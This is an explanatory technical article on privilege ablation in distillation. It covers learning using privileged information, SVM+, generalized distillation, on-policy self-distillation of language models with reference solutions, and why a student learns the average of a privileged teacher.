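# Privilege ablation: testing whether a student learned a mechanism or a shortcut from a teacher with extra information

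## What is a privileged teacher, and what can its student learn from it?

In machine learning, a privileged teacher is a model that helps train another model, the student, using information the student will never have. A driving program that reads the exact position of every car from a simulator can teach one that has only a camera. A language model with a worked solution in its prompt can teach one that has only the problem. This information is often available during training, so ignoring it seems wasteful. But the student may copy behaviour that only makes sense for a model with the extra information. Privilege ablation tests for this by removing or replacing that information, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

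("Teacher", "student" and "sees" are the field's own words. Both parties are programs, and a model "sees" a text when that text is part of its input.)

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A classifier gives a probability to every label. For a photograph of a husky, it might give 0.85 to "dog", 0.14 to "wolf" and almost nothing to "teapot". In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student trains on all of these probabilities, called "soft targets". It can learn from them that huskies look rather like wolves, which the label "dog" alone doesn't show.

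A language model does the same thing with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. Distilling a language model therefore means matching the student's distribution to the teacher's at every position. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes the outcome than Q does, measured on a log scale.

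$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Suppose the teacher puts 0.9 on the token "2" and 0.1 on "3", while the student splits its probability evenly. The divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logs) with the teacher as P, and about 0.51 with the student as P. The order also matters in training. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method described below, that the forward KL, with the teacher first, pushes the student to cover all the options that are plausible under the teacher's distribution, while the reverse KL pushes it to settle on one of them.

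Distillation methods also differ in the text on which they compare the two models. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text from another source, typically the teacher. This is simple, but the student only trains on continuing good text, while in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, so small errors compound. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it, so training resembles use. Real training runs combine the two. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open language models from Alibaba, describes training the smaller models first on teachers' outputs and then on their own responses, minimising the KL divergence from a larger Qwen3 model. This took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training used for the largest models.

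### Information that exists only in training

In the Qwen3 case, the teacher is the stronger model. A privileged teacher need not be stronger, but it has privileged information, which Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, define as information available during training but not at test time (the theory dates from 2009). In one of their examples, a program has to classify biopsy images as cancer or not cancer from the pixels alone, because a surgeon in the middle of an operation has no time to consult a pathologist. For past patients, the hospital also has the pathologist's report, which describes which cells are proliferating among which others. The report can help train the program even though no report will exist when the program runs.

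Robotics also uses privileged teachers. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that read the true street layout and the positions of all traffic participants directly from a simulator. This agent then taught a second one that had only camera images, and the second agent completed every task in the original version of CARLA, a standard driving benchmark. Using two stages separates deciding what to do on the road from seeing it, so that the decision problem can be solved first. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes the later form of this method, in which the teacher learns control by trial and error using the simulator's state, and a visual student then learns by imitating the teacher.

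The third case is a maths problem with a worked solution beside it. In an example from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the student's prompt contains only the question: find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt contains the same question, then the solution (differentiate to get 6x + 2, put in 2, get 14), then a request to solve the problem in its own way. A privileged text like this solution is called the *reference*. As Robert and Qader point out, the teacher is better informed than the student but no stronger, because both start as the same model.

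*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) argued that privileged information and distillation belong together because both are cases of one machine teaching another. Language-model work from 2026 combines the two, and most of the evidence on privilege ablation comes from that work.

### On-policy self-distillation

The method that Zhao and colleagues introduced is on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD. One round of it goes like this.

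1. The student receives the problem alone and writes a response, in their experiments at most 1,024 tokens long.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model as it was before training, receives the problem and the reference. It writes nothing. The trainer feeds it the student's response and records, at every position, the probability it gives to each possible next token. (For Qwen3 the vocabulary runs to about 150,000 tokens, so this is a great deal of feedback for one short response.)
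3. The trainer computes the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position and averages over the response.
4. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to shrink that average. The teacher stays as it was.

Written out, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_n \,\|\, S_n)\right]$$

where the two distributions compared at position n are

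$$T_n = P_{\theta_0}(\text{next token} \mid x, r, y_{<n}), \qquad S_n = P_{\theta}(\text{next token} \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Here x is the problem, r is the reference, and y is the student's response, which is N tokens long; y with the subscript "<n" is the part of the response before position n. T is the teacher's distribution, S is the student's, and the vertical bar means "given". Both models are given the problem and the partial response, but only the teacher is given r. 𝔼 is the average over the problems in the dataset and the responses the student might write. Training changes only θ, the student's weights; the teacher keeps θ₀, the weights from before training.

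The update raises the student's score for a token when the teacher gives it more probability than the student does, and lowers the score when the teacher gives it less. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical ones (numerals, operators, words like "factor") and stylistic ones ("wait", "so", "maybe"), and found that teacher and student diverged far more on the stylistic ones. In the set-up they adopted, the average divergence for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.85 on style tokens and 0.14 on maths tokens. They therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the sum, so that the loss would not mostly teach style. They measured the divergence on only ten problems, but the gap is wide and also appeared in the larger models they tried.

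The formula has no term for whether the student's answer is right. The loss falls when the student's predictions move closer to the teacher's, whatever made them differ. Scores still improved over 100 training steps. Qwen3-1.7B's average on three sets of competition problems rose from 37.1 to 42.5 per cent, and the larger Qwen3-8B's rose from 61.8 to 63.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to the reference solution. In their view, a capable model can follow a solution it is given and use it to evaluate the predictions it makes without the solution.

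### Thinking mode

Many later results depend on thinking mode, a setting in which some language models produce a long reasoning trace, with false starts and second thoughts, before answering. With the mode off, the model answers directly. Qwen3 uses the same weights for both modes. Its developers fine-tuned it on examples of each, and a flag in the prompt selects between them. When thinking is off, the prompt format supplies an empty thinking block, and the model continues from there with its answer.

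*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, before any extra training, averaged 63.1 per cent on the same three competition sets with thinking on and 19.3 per cent with thinking off.

Zhao and colleagues ran OPSD with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, because this pairing gave the largest divergence on maths tokens of the four possible and led to the best scores. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that the teacher therefore differs from the student both in having the solution and in thinking. The difference in thinking is itself a training signal. Even without the solution, a thinking teacher will disagree with a direct-answering student about which token should come next, and the student will still move towards the teacher.

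Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that a teacher without a reference starts out identical to its student if the two share the prompt, the thinking mode, the initial weights and the scoring temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities being compared). The initial loss is then exactly zero, and the student has nothing to learn. If the teacher is given a reference under these conditions, any disagreement at the start of training must come from that reference. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher and student also differ in thinking mode, so a gain of a point or two could come from either the reference or the mode. The two modes of one model are more than forty points apart, so a little thinking that carried over into direct answers could look like a large success for the reference.

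### Mechanism or shortcut

Even if the reference has an effect, it could be the wrong one. For example, a student might have to solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 while its teacher's prompt ends in "so x = 3 or x = 4".

If the student has written "We need two numbers that add up to 7 and", a teacher that has read the solution will put nearly all its probability on "multiply" as the next word. The student can use this because the 7 and the 12 are in the equation, and the same method solves x² − 9x + 20 = 0 and many others. A student that learns it has learned a *mechanism*, which is a way of getting from its own input to a correct output that keeps working on new cases.

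If the student has written "The roots are" with no working, the teacher puts nearly all its probability on "3" because the 3 is in its prompt. The student has computed nothing, so it spreads its probability over several numbers. The loss penalizes that spread and pushes the student to concentrate its probability on one number. Over thousands of problems, the student can learn to state the roots early and confidently, as if it already knew them, but it can't learn from this what the roots of the next equation are. This is a *shortcut*, a cue or habit that scores well in training but fails, or is missing, in use. Both lessons can come from the same reference, even within a single response.

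Traces of the second lesson are sometimes visible in the text. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) counts them with a rule-based detector, which flags a response if it mentions a solution that its prompt did not contain, expresses certainty about the answer without deriving it nearby, or uses hints about the answer from outside the prompt. The detector does not check whether the mathematics is correct, and a habit of early confidence can be too subtle for any such rule to catch.

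*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" in an older and broader sense, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. That network could see the corners it relied on, but a privileged teacher's student never receives the cue that the teacher relies on, so it can only imitate the behavior that the cue made reasonable.

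In the stars and moons example, the rule about corners and the rule about shapes give the same answers on pictures like the training ones, so a good score on those pictures doesn't show which rule was learned. Similarly, a student of a privileged teacher may score better because it learned a method from the reference, or because it learned a habit from the reference that only helps on the test problems. It may also score better because its direct answers now draw on a thinking mode it already had, in which case the reference did nothing. To find out which of these happened, an experimenter has to work out what to remove from the teacher.

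## When does training-only information help a student that never sees it?

Privileged information can affect a student only through training, by changing which rule the student learns to apply to its own input. The theory of how this might work is older than distillation. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, sketched it in a 2006 afterword under the name "learning using hidden information", and *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) developed it as learning using privileged information. In this setup, each training example is a triplet (x, x\*, y), which adds privileged information x\* to the usual input x and label y. The goal is still to learn a rule that predicts y from x alone.

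Training-only information is meant to let a student learn from fewer examples, so a student with unlimited examples would not need it. Vapnik and Izmailov observe that human students need far fewer examples than learning machines do, and that human students have teachers who explain things. They therefore study how much a good explanation can reduce the number of examples a student needs.

### Learning which examples are hard

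The first method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes labelled +1 and −1 and tries to leave a margin on either side. Real classes overlap, so the SVM gives each training example a *slack*, the amount by which that example may violate the margin. It then solves

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

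Here w and b define the boundary, ξᵢ is the slack of example i, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. An example with slack 0 must lie on the correct side of the boundary with the full margin. With slack 10, the left-hand side only has to be at least −9. Almost any reasonable boundary satisfies this, so the example hardly affects where the boundary goes.

Given 1,000 examples with ten measurements each, the learner must find 11 numbers for the boundary and 1,000 slacks, one for each example. Vapnik and Izmailov guessed that this explains why SVMs learn so much more slowly when the classes overlap. To test this, they imagined an oracle that supplies the slacks for the best possible boundary. The learner then has only the 11 numbers to find, and its error provably approaches that of the best boundary at a rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples, compared with the usual 1/√n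 for overlapping classes. By their reckoning, the learner would need 320 examples instead of 100,000.

No real teacher knows the slacks. A real teacher may, however, have data from which the slacks are predictable, and SVM+ makes use of that. In the version that Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, set out, a linear function of the privileged data replaces each slack:

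$$\min_{w,\,b,\,w^*,\,d}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^*\cdot x_i^* + d)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ \ge\ 1-(w^*\cdot x_i^* + d),\qquad w^*\cdot x_i^* + d\ \ge\ 0$$

If x\* has five measurements, the number of unknowns in the example above falls from 1,011 to 17. (The term with γ keeps the slack function simple.) After training, w\* and d are no longer needed. The classifier labels a new case by the sign of w·x + b, which does not include x\*.

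Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, interpret SVM+ as a way of telling the learner which examples are easy and which are hard. In the biopsy example, where a pathologist wrote that there were "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin", the slack function can assign a large slack, so the boundary doesn't have to shift to classify that image correctly. The value of x\* to SVM+ therefore depends on how well it predicts which examples the student will find hard. This is separate from whether x\* reveals the label, since either can be true without the other.

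Sharmanska and colleagues also proposed a variant, Margin Transfer, which trains a teacher SVM on the privileged data and then requires a large margin from the student only on examples where the teacher achieved one. It assumes that examples too hard for the teacher are also too hard for the student, which is reasonable if the student's data is less informative. It is less safe to assume that examples easy for the teacher are easy for the student, because the student's data may not be enough to classify them.

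Vapnik's lecture slides, *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, give results for sorting proteins into families. The student receives only the amino-acid sequence, and the privileged information is the protein's three-dimensional structure. Across 77 cases, SVM+ had a lower error rate than the plain SVM in 66 and the same rate in 11. Some gains were very large, such as a drop in error from 43.3 to 6.7 per cent for one pair of families. For another pair, the error stayed at 36.2 per cent with or without the privileged data, even though a classifier that used the structure directly made no errors.

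### The conditions for faster learning

The theorem about the oracle assumes perfect slacks. With a real teacher, the learner has to estimate the slack function from the same limited examples, and in standard situations that estimate improves only at the slow rate. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that it can improve faster if the privileged data and the set of candidate slack functions suit the problem, but they call it a "guess" that a good teacher will choose them so well.

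Pechyony and Vapnik turned the guess into explicit assumptions for a general form of SVM+ called privileged empirical risk minimisation (privileged ERM). Ordinary ERM picks the rule with the lowest error on the training set. Privileged ERM picks a decision rule together with a "correcting function" of x\*, and penalises the rule for doing worse on an example than the correcting function does. The main assumption is that some available correcting function matches the best decision rule's loss on every example. If so, and if the combined problem also allows fast learning, the student's error approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/n, even where learning from x alone has a rate of 1/√n.

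They also built a small problem in which this happens. It has four possible inputs, and the best available rule has a rival whose error rate is only 3ε higher. A learner that sees only x needs many examples to tell the two apart. The teacher's data place the four cases differently, so that no correcting function can stand in for the rival without a much higher error of its own. The advantage in learning rate lasts up to about 1/(18ε²) examples, or 555 if ε is 0.01. This proves that privileged information can speed up learning, but the teacher in the proof knew exactly which wrong rule to steer the student away from.

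In one step of their 2010 analysis, Pechyony and Vapnik wrongly claimed that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the capacities of the decision rules and the correcting functions. Theorists measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. (For straight lines in a plane, it is three.) *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the rules and the functions each have capacity d but the combined problem has capacity 3d. It traces the error to two quantifiers in the wrong order. For yes-or-no losses, it shows that the sum is still correct up to a constant factor, so the error has only a limited effect on the fast rate.

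Their second result restricts privileged ERM more. In the version they analyse, the correcting function marks training examples to ignore. Each ignored example adds one to the learner's loss, as does each remaining example it gets wrong. If the privileged data are rich enough, some function of them will always pick out exactly the training examples that a decision rule gets wrong, but that function may not pick out the right examples in new data. Sharoni and Sabato compare the best available error guarantees with and without privileged information. The guarantee with privileged information can be better only if the capacity of the correcting functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the decision rules.

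Unless further assumptions hold, this limit excludes the seemingly ideal use of sharp images to help train a classifier for blurry ones. It fits the biopsy case better. Vapnik and Izmailov had argued that a pathologist's report is useful partly because its narrow vocabulary describes only the growth of cells, whereas pixels can also depict buildings and faces. The limit applies to worst-case guarantees for one method, and a particular student may still do well outside it. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information could make the computation easier. Learners usually minimise a smooth stand-in for the error rate, which an outlier can distort badly, so knowing which examples to leave out may help.

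### Passing on what the teacher has learned

SVM+ uses the extra information only to set how much each example counts for the student. Vapnik and Izmailov's later method, knowledge transfer, also passes on some of that information's content. It trains a classifier on x\*, breaks that classifier into a few simple components, and fits functions that predict the value of each component from x. The student then uses these predictions as extra inputs.

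Vapnik and Izmailov tried a simple version on spotting targets in aerial video. The student had 15 features from a wide-angle, low-resolution camera, and the privileged information was 116 features from a high-resolution camera with a narrow view. With 192 training examples, the student closed almost 70 per cent of the gap in error between a classifier using the wide camera and one using the narrow camera. This method works only to the extent that the privileged information, x\*, can be predicted from the student's input, x. For the biopsies, Vapnik and Izmailov assume that it can, because all the information in the pathologist's report comes from the image. But in another of their examples, the task is to predict the outcome of an operation and the privileged information is the surgical record. Nobody can tell from a patient's file beforehand which complications will occur.

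Lopez-Paz and colleagues took a different route, partly because predicting x\* from x can be harder than the task itself. (Writing a pathology report from pixels is harder than answering "cancer or not".) Their method, generalized distillation, passes on only the teacher's opinion of each label:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x\*.
2. Record its soft labels, s = softmax(f(x\*)/T), where f(x\*) is the teacher's vector of raw scores, the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and a higher temperature T makes those probabilities more even.
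3. Train a student on x to minimise (1 − λ)·ℓ(y, student) + λ·ℓ(s, student), where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for putting low probability on the target.

The imitation parameter λ runs from 0, where the student learns only from the true labels, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher. If x\* equals x and the teacher is the larger model, this is ordinary distillation. In the privileged case, the teacher should be the simpler model, because it has better information and so needs less capacity.

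The argument for faster learning compares two bounds on how far the student's error lies above that of the true rule. Write |S| and |T| for the capacities of the student and the teacher:

$$\text{alone:}\quad O\!\left(\frac{|S|}{\sqrt{n}}\right)+\varepsilon_S \qquad\qquad \text{with a teacher:}\quad O\!\left(\frac{|S|+|T|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_T+\varepsilon_L$$

The ε terms are errors that no amount of data removes: what the student's model cannot express of the truth (ε with subscript S), what the teacher's cannot express of the truth (T), and what the student's cannot express of the teacher (L). The teacher helps if it is simple, if the student can express what the teacher does, and if α is greater than ½. Everything to do with speed depends on α. Lopez-Paz and colleagues "believe" that it generally exceeds ½, on the grounds that a probability carries more information than a bare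 label, but they do not prove it. (The argument also assumes a teacher fitted to labelled examples, so these rates do not carry over to OPSD's frozen teacher.)

### Four experiments

Lopez-Paz and colleagues then tested the method on four artificial problems, which show more clearly than the bounds when distillation works. In each problem, an input x consists of 50 random numbers, a hidden vector α of 50 weights determines the label, and the student has 200 training examples. They set λ = 1, so the student never sees the true labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on new cases, averaged over 100 repetitions.

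| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Clean features | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| Relevant features | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Relevant features that differ by example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

In the clean-labels case, the label is the sign of α·x plus noise, and the teacher sees α·x without the noise. The noise flips 4–5% of the labels, which limits even the teacher to 96% accuracy. A student trained without the teacher has to average out these errors. The distilled student is instead trained on a smooth, noiseless function of α·x. Since α·x is a weighted sum of numbers the student can see, a little over 50 examples would in principle be enough to solve for the weights. The distilled student's accuracy ends up within one percentage point of the teacher's.

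*Clean features.* The label depends on clean measurements, and the student sees those measurements with noise of equal size added to each. The teacher's help raised accuracy by two points, which was not statistically significant. Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain that the clean values are independent of the noise, so the teacher knows nothing that would help the student remove noise from a new input. A short calculation supports this explanation, showing that even a student that knew α exactly would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because its input would still be noisy. The student reached 68 per cent without help, so a teacher could have added at most about seven points.

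*Relevant features.* Only three of the 50 numbers affect the label, the same three in every case, and the teacher sees only those. It learns quickly because it has only three weights to fit. Its soft labels depend on only those three of the student's inputs, so the student can learn from them which inputs matter. That information applies to every new case because it describes the whole problem.

*Relevant features that differ by example.* Here the three numbers that count change from one example to the next. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this to a box drawn around the object in each photograph. The teacher sees the contents of the box and does almost perfectly. The student sees all 50 numbers and barely beats a coin toss, with or without the teacher. The rule is linear in what the teacher sees, but it is not linear in x, so a linear student cannot express it. A more flexible student would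 not get far either, since the choice of three is random and nothing in x indicates it. (With real photographs there is more hope, because a student can learn to find the object.)

The teachers all score between 90 and 98 per cent, so a teacher's accuracy doesn't predict how much its student will gain. In the two problems where distillation works, the teacher conveys a fixed fact about the task (the weights or which features matter) that the student can apply to its own input. In the two where it fails, the student would need the teacher's extra information for every new case.

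### When a more predictive feature teaches less

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* that a feature that predicts the answer very well can be a bad choice of privileged information. They studied online shopping, where a program has to rank products so that the ones a customer will buy come first. A click on a product is an excellent predictor of a purchase, but it happens only after the ranking is on the screen.

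They gave the teacher the privileged features along with everything the student sees, and compared the result with self-distillation, in which the teacher sees only what the student sees. This is a privilege ablation because the two set-ups differ only in the privileged features. On three public datasets, self-distillation barely helped the student, while the privileged teacher clearly helped. On the Yahoo data, for example, the score for the top eight places (where 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.517 without distillation, 0.522 with self-distillation and 0.566 with a privileged teacher. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, 0.015 and 0.011. On those two, a teacher that saw only the privileged features, as in generalized distillation, made the student worse than no teacher did.

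On data from Amazon's search logs, Yang and colleagues reported every score relative to a model trained without distillation.

| Teacher's extra information | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-distillation) | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Roughly a third of the gain from the click teacher, 2.8 of 8.2 points, is therefore available without privileged information. The teacher given data on what went into the cart was almost twice as good as the one given only the product's position, but its student was slightly worse than the other teacher's student.

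These differences between students are small, but a more controlled experiment on the Yahoo data showed the pattern more clearly. Yang and colleagues gave the student all the ordinary features, generated one artificial privileged feature, and varied that feature's correlation with the label. As the correlation rose, the student's performance first improved and then declined. At the extreme, where the privileged feature is identical to the label, the teacher can copy it, including any noise, and its "soft" labels are the same as the original labels.

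Yang and colleagues explain the decline through variance, meaning how much an estimate would change if one drew a new training sample. They work it out for a linear model, in which the label is

$$y = x\cdot w + u\cdot v + \text{noise}$$

The student sees x and has to estimate the weights w. It never sees u, so from its point of view u·v is more noise. The teacher sees z, the first few components of u, and can separate their effect from that of x. There are n labelled examples and m unlabelled ones, for which the teacher supplies predictions. Apart from a small remainder, the expected squared error in the student's estimate of w is

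$$\frac{d_x\left(\sigma^2+\|v\|^2-\|v_z\|^2\right)}{n-d_x-d_z-1}\;+\;\frac{d_x\,\|v_z\|^2}{n+m-d_x-1}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, the two d's count the components of x and z, and v with subscript z is the part of v that belongs to z. Showing the teacher more of u shrinks the numerator of the first fraction, because less of the variation in y remains unexplained. It also shrinks the denominator, because the teacher has to estimate more weights from the same n labels. Yang and colleagues give an example with 30 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples, ten components each in x and u, σ = 15, and v running from 10 down to 1. With those values the formula gives an error of about 321 with no privileged features, 212 with the six strongest, and 268 with all ten. The last four features explain little and cost the teacher four more estimates.

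This explains a decline when extra predictive power comes from extra features. It doesn't fully explain the Yahoo experiment, which always had one privileged feature. Under the formula, a more predictive feature is better when the number of features is fixed. But unlike in the linear model, the privileged feature in the experiment shares the random part of the label, so a teacher that relies on it passes that randomness on to the student. In both cases, the teacher is accurate about the training labels for reasons the student can't use.

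### How much of the gain came from the privileged information?

By 2024, many studies had reported successful learning with privileged information. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, tried to reproduce the gains from some of the best-known studies by other means.

Provodin and colleagues first added more data to Lopez-Paz and colleagues' artificial problems. In the clean-labels problem, the accuracy of the student without a teacher rose from 87 per cent with 200 examples to 95 per cent with 2,000, matching the distilled student. In the relevant-features problem, it rose from 84 to 97 per cent with 5,000 examples. These results don't contradict the original theory, which was about reaching the same accuracy with fewer examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also noted that a teacher helps most when data are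 scarce. Provodin and colleagues' objection here is that real privileged information is seldom as good as an exact distance to the boundary.

Their other checks did more damage. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also trained a student on images of handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with a teacher that saw the full 28 × 28. The distilled student was ahead after 50 passes through the data, which is where the original experiment stopped. When Provodin and colleagues let training continue, the lead disappeared. (The distilled student had also needed a teacher with 50 passes of its own, so the comparison had not been an equal one.)

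A further experiment used data from a robot arm, and Provodin and colleagues found an apparent mistake in its code. The code divided the teacher's outputs by the temperature T, which pushes all the targets towards zero when T is high. When they replaced the teacher with a constant zero, they got the best student of all, so the reported gain did not come from what the teacher knew.

Provodin and colleagues used the same kind of control on TRAM, a newer method that Collier and colleagues introduced in 2022. TRAM is a neural network with shared lower layers and two output branches. The shared layers first train together with a branch that also sees the privileged information, then stay fixed while the other branch trains without it. In the demonstration, the labels follow a sine curve, except that 30 per cent come from an annotator who answers at random, and the privileged information identifies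 those labels. TRAM learned faster than a plain network, but it performed identically when the researchers replaced the privileged information with zeros. The advantage came from the two-branch design, and the plain network caught up with longer training.

Lastly, they compared the methods on four real datasets: repeat purchases in an online shop, heart disease, hazardous asteroids, and smoking and drinking. The first two rows of the table use a ranking score, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The last two rows give accuracy as a percentage.

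| Dataset | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that the privileged information helped models that could see it. None of that benefit reached the students, and TRAM hurt performance on the smoking and drinking data. However, the theory predicts the smallest gains where labels are plentiful, and these datasets are fairly large, with about 90,000 entries in the asteroid data and about 260,000 in the health survey.

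Provodin and colleagues also questioned the linear analysis of Yang and colleagues. They repeated the proof without unlabelled examples and found that the distilled student is then slightly worse than one with no teacher. They concluded that the gain comes largely from the unlabelled data. But the privileged features are needed too, because the formula shows no gain from unlabelled examples without them. The teacher needs the privileged features to make predictions less noisy than the labels, and it needs unlabelled examples on which to make them.

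Most searches in the ranking datasets led to no recorded purchase or other positive label, so Yang and colleagues treated them as unlabelled. The privileged teacher's lead over self-distillation grew as positive labels became rarer. Provodin and colleagues did not rerun the ranking or protein experiments, and they state that their results do not rule out a real transfer of knowledge. Of the gains described here, the ranking gains have the best support, because Yang and colleagues measured them against a teacher without the extra information.

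## Why can a perfect teacher have nothing to pass on?

Some of the failures in the previous section had ordinary causes, such as a student too simple to express the rule it needed. But suppose the teacher always acts correctly, the training data are unlimited, and the student can represent any rule that uses only its own input. Distillation can still produce a student that acts at random, because the student learns the privileged teacher's average behaviour, and an average of correct actions can be a poor action.

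### The average teacher

Let h be everything the student has seen so far, which for a language model is the problem and the response up to this point. Let U be the hidden information and a the next action (or token). The teacher's distribution is q(a | h, U) and the student's is π(a | h). Several values of U may be possible for the same h, and the student has to give the same distribution for all of them. The *average teacher* at h is

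$$\bar q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,q(a \mid h, U)\,\middle|\,h\,\right]$$

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, a paper on a variant of OPSD, use it to split the forward KL loss into two parts. They begin with the log ratio inside the KL divergence:

$$\log\frac{q(a\mid h,U)}{\pi(a\mid h)} = \log\frac{q(a\mid h,U)}{\bar q(a\mid h)} + \log\frac{\bar q(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid h)}$$

The last term does not contain U, so averaging it over U has the same effect as replacing the teacher with the average teacher. The expected loss is therefore

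$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \bar q)\right]}_{I(A;\,U\,\mid\,h)} + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero exactly when the student equals the average teacher. An ideal student therefore learns to match the average teacher, however good the teacher is.

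The first term is the loss that remains. It equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action A and the hidden information U given h, which is how much someone who already knows h would learn about the teacher's next action by finding out U. It is zero if the teacher acts the same way for every value of U that is possible given h, and large if the choice of action depends on U.

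For example, let U be a coin toss, and let the teacher put 0.9 on "left" after heads and 0.9 on "right" after tails. The average teacher puts 0.5 on each. The divergence from either version of the teacher to this average is about 0.37, and training cannot lower it.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) had already proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that the student learns the average teacher when the loss is cross-entropy. (Cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't change, so the same student minimizes both losses.) They call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what its student learns the *imitation gap*.

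### What changes under reverse KL

If training minimises the reverse KL instead, with the student's distribution first, the best student is a geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid h, U)\,\middle|\,h\right]\right)$$

A value near zero lowers a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic mean. An action therefore keeps its probability only if the teacher assigns it a probability well above zero under every likely value of U.

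Suppose the teacher in the coin example can also stop and look around. It puts 0.9 on the correct direction, 0.099 on looking and 0.001 on the wrong direction. A student trained with forward KL looks about 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a direction at random. A student trained with reverse KL looks about 62 per cent of the time, which is an improvement only because looking is useful here. Reverse KL favours actions that are reasonably likely under every version of the teacher, and such an action could just as easily be a filler word. If no action has nonzero probability under every version, the reverse KL loss is infinite for every student.

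Reverse KL tends to make a student settle on one option when the student can't express the teacher's whole distribution, as when a single bell curve can't cover two peaks. If the student can express any distribution, reverse KL doesn't favor left over right in this example.

Under either divergence, an action that the teacher never takes, whatever the value of U, gets no probability at all.

### The lighthouse

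Weihs and colleagues illustrate the imitation gap with a corridor whose squares are numbered from −N to N. The walker starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end, so it reaches the goal in N steps. The student sees only i squares in each direction but remembers everything it has done.

Without the teacher's knowledge, the best policy is to search. The walker picks a direction and goes N − i steps, until that end comes into view. Half the time the goal is there, and the trip takes N steps. Otherwise the walker turns round and covers another 2N − i steps to the far end, for a total of 3N − 2i. The average trip takes 2N − i steps.

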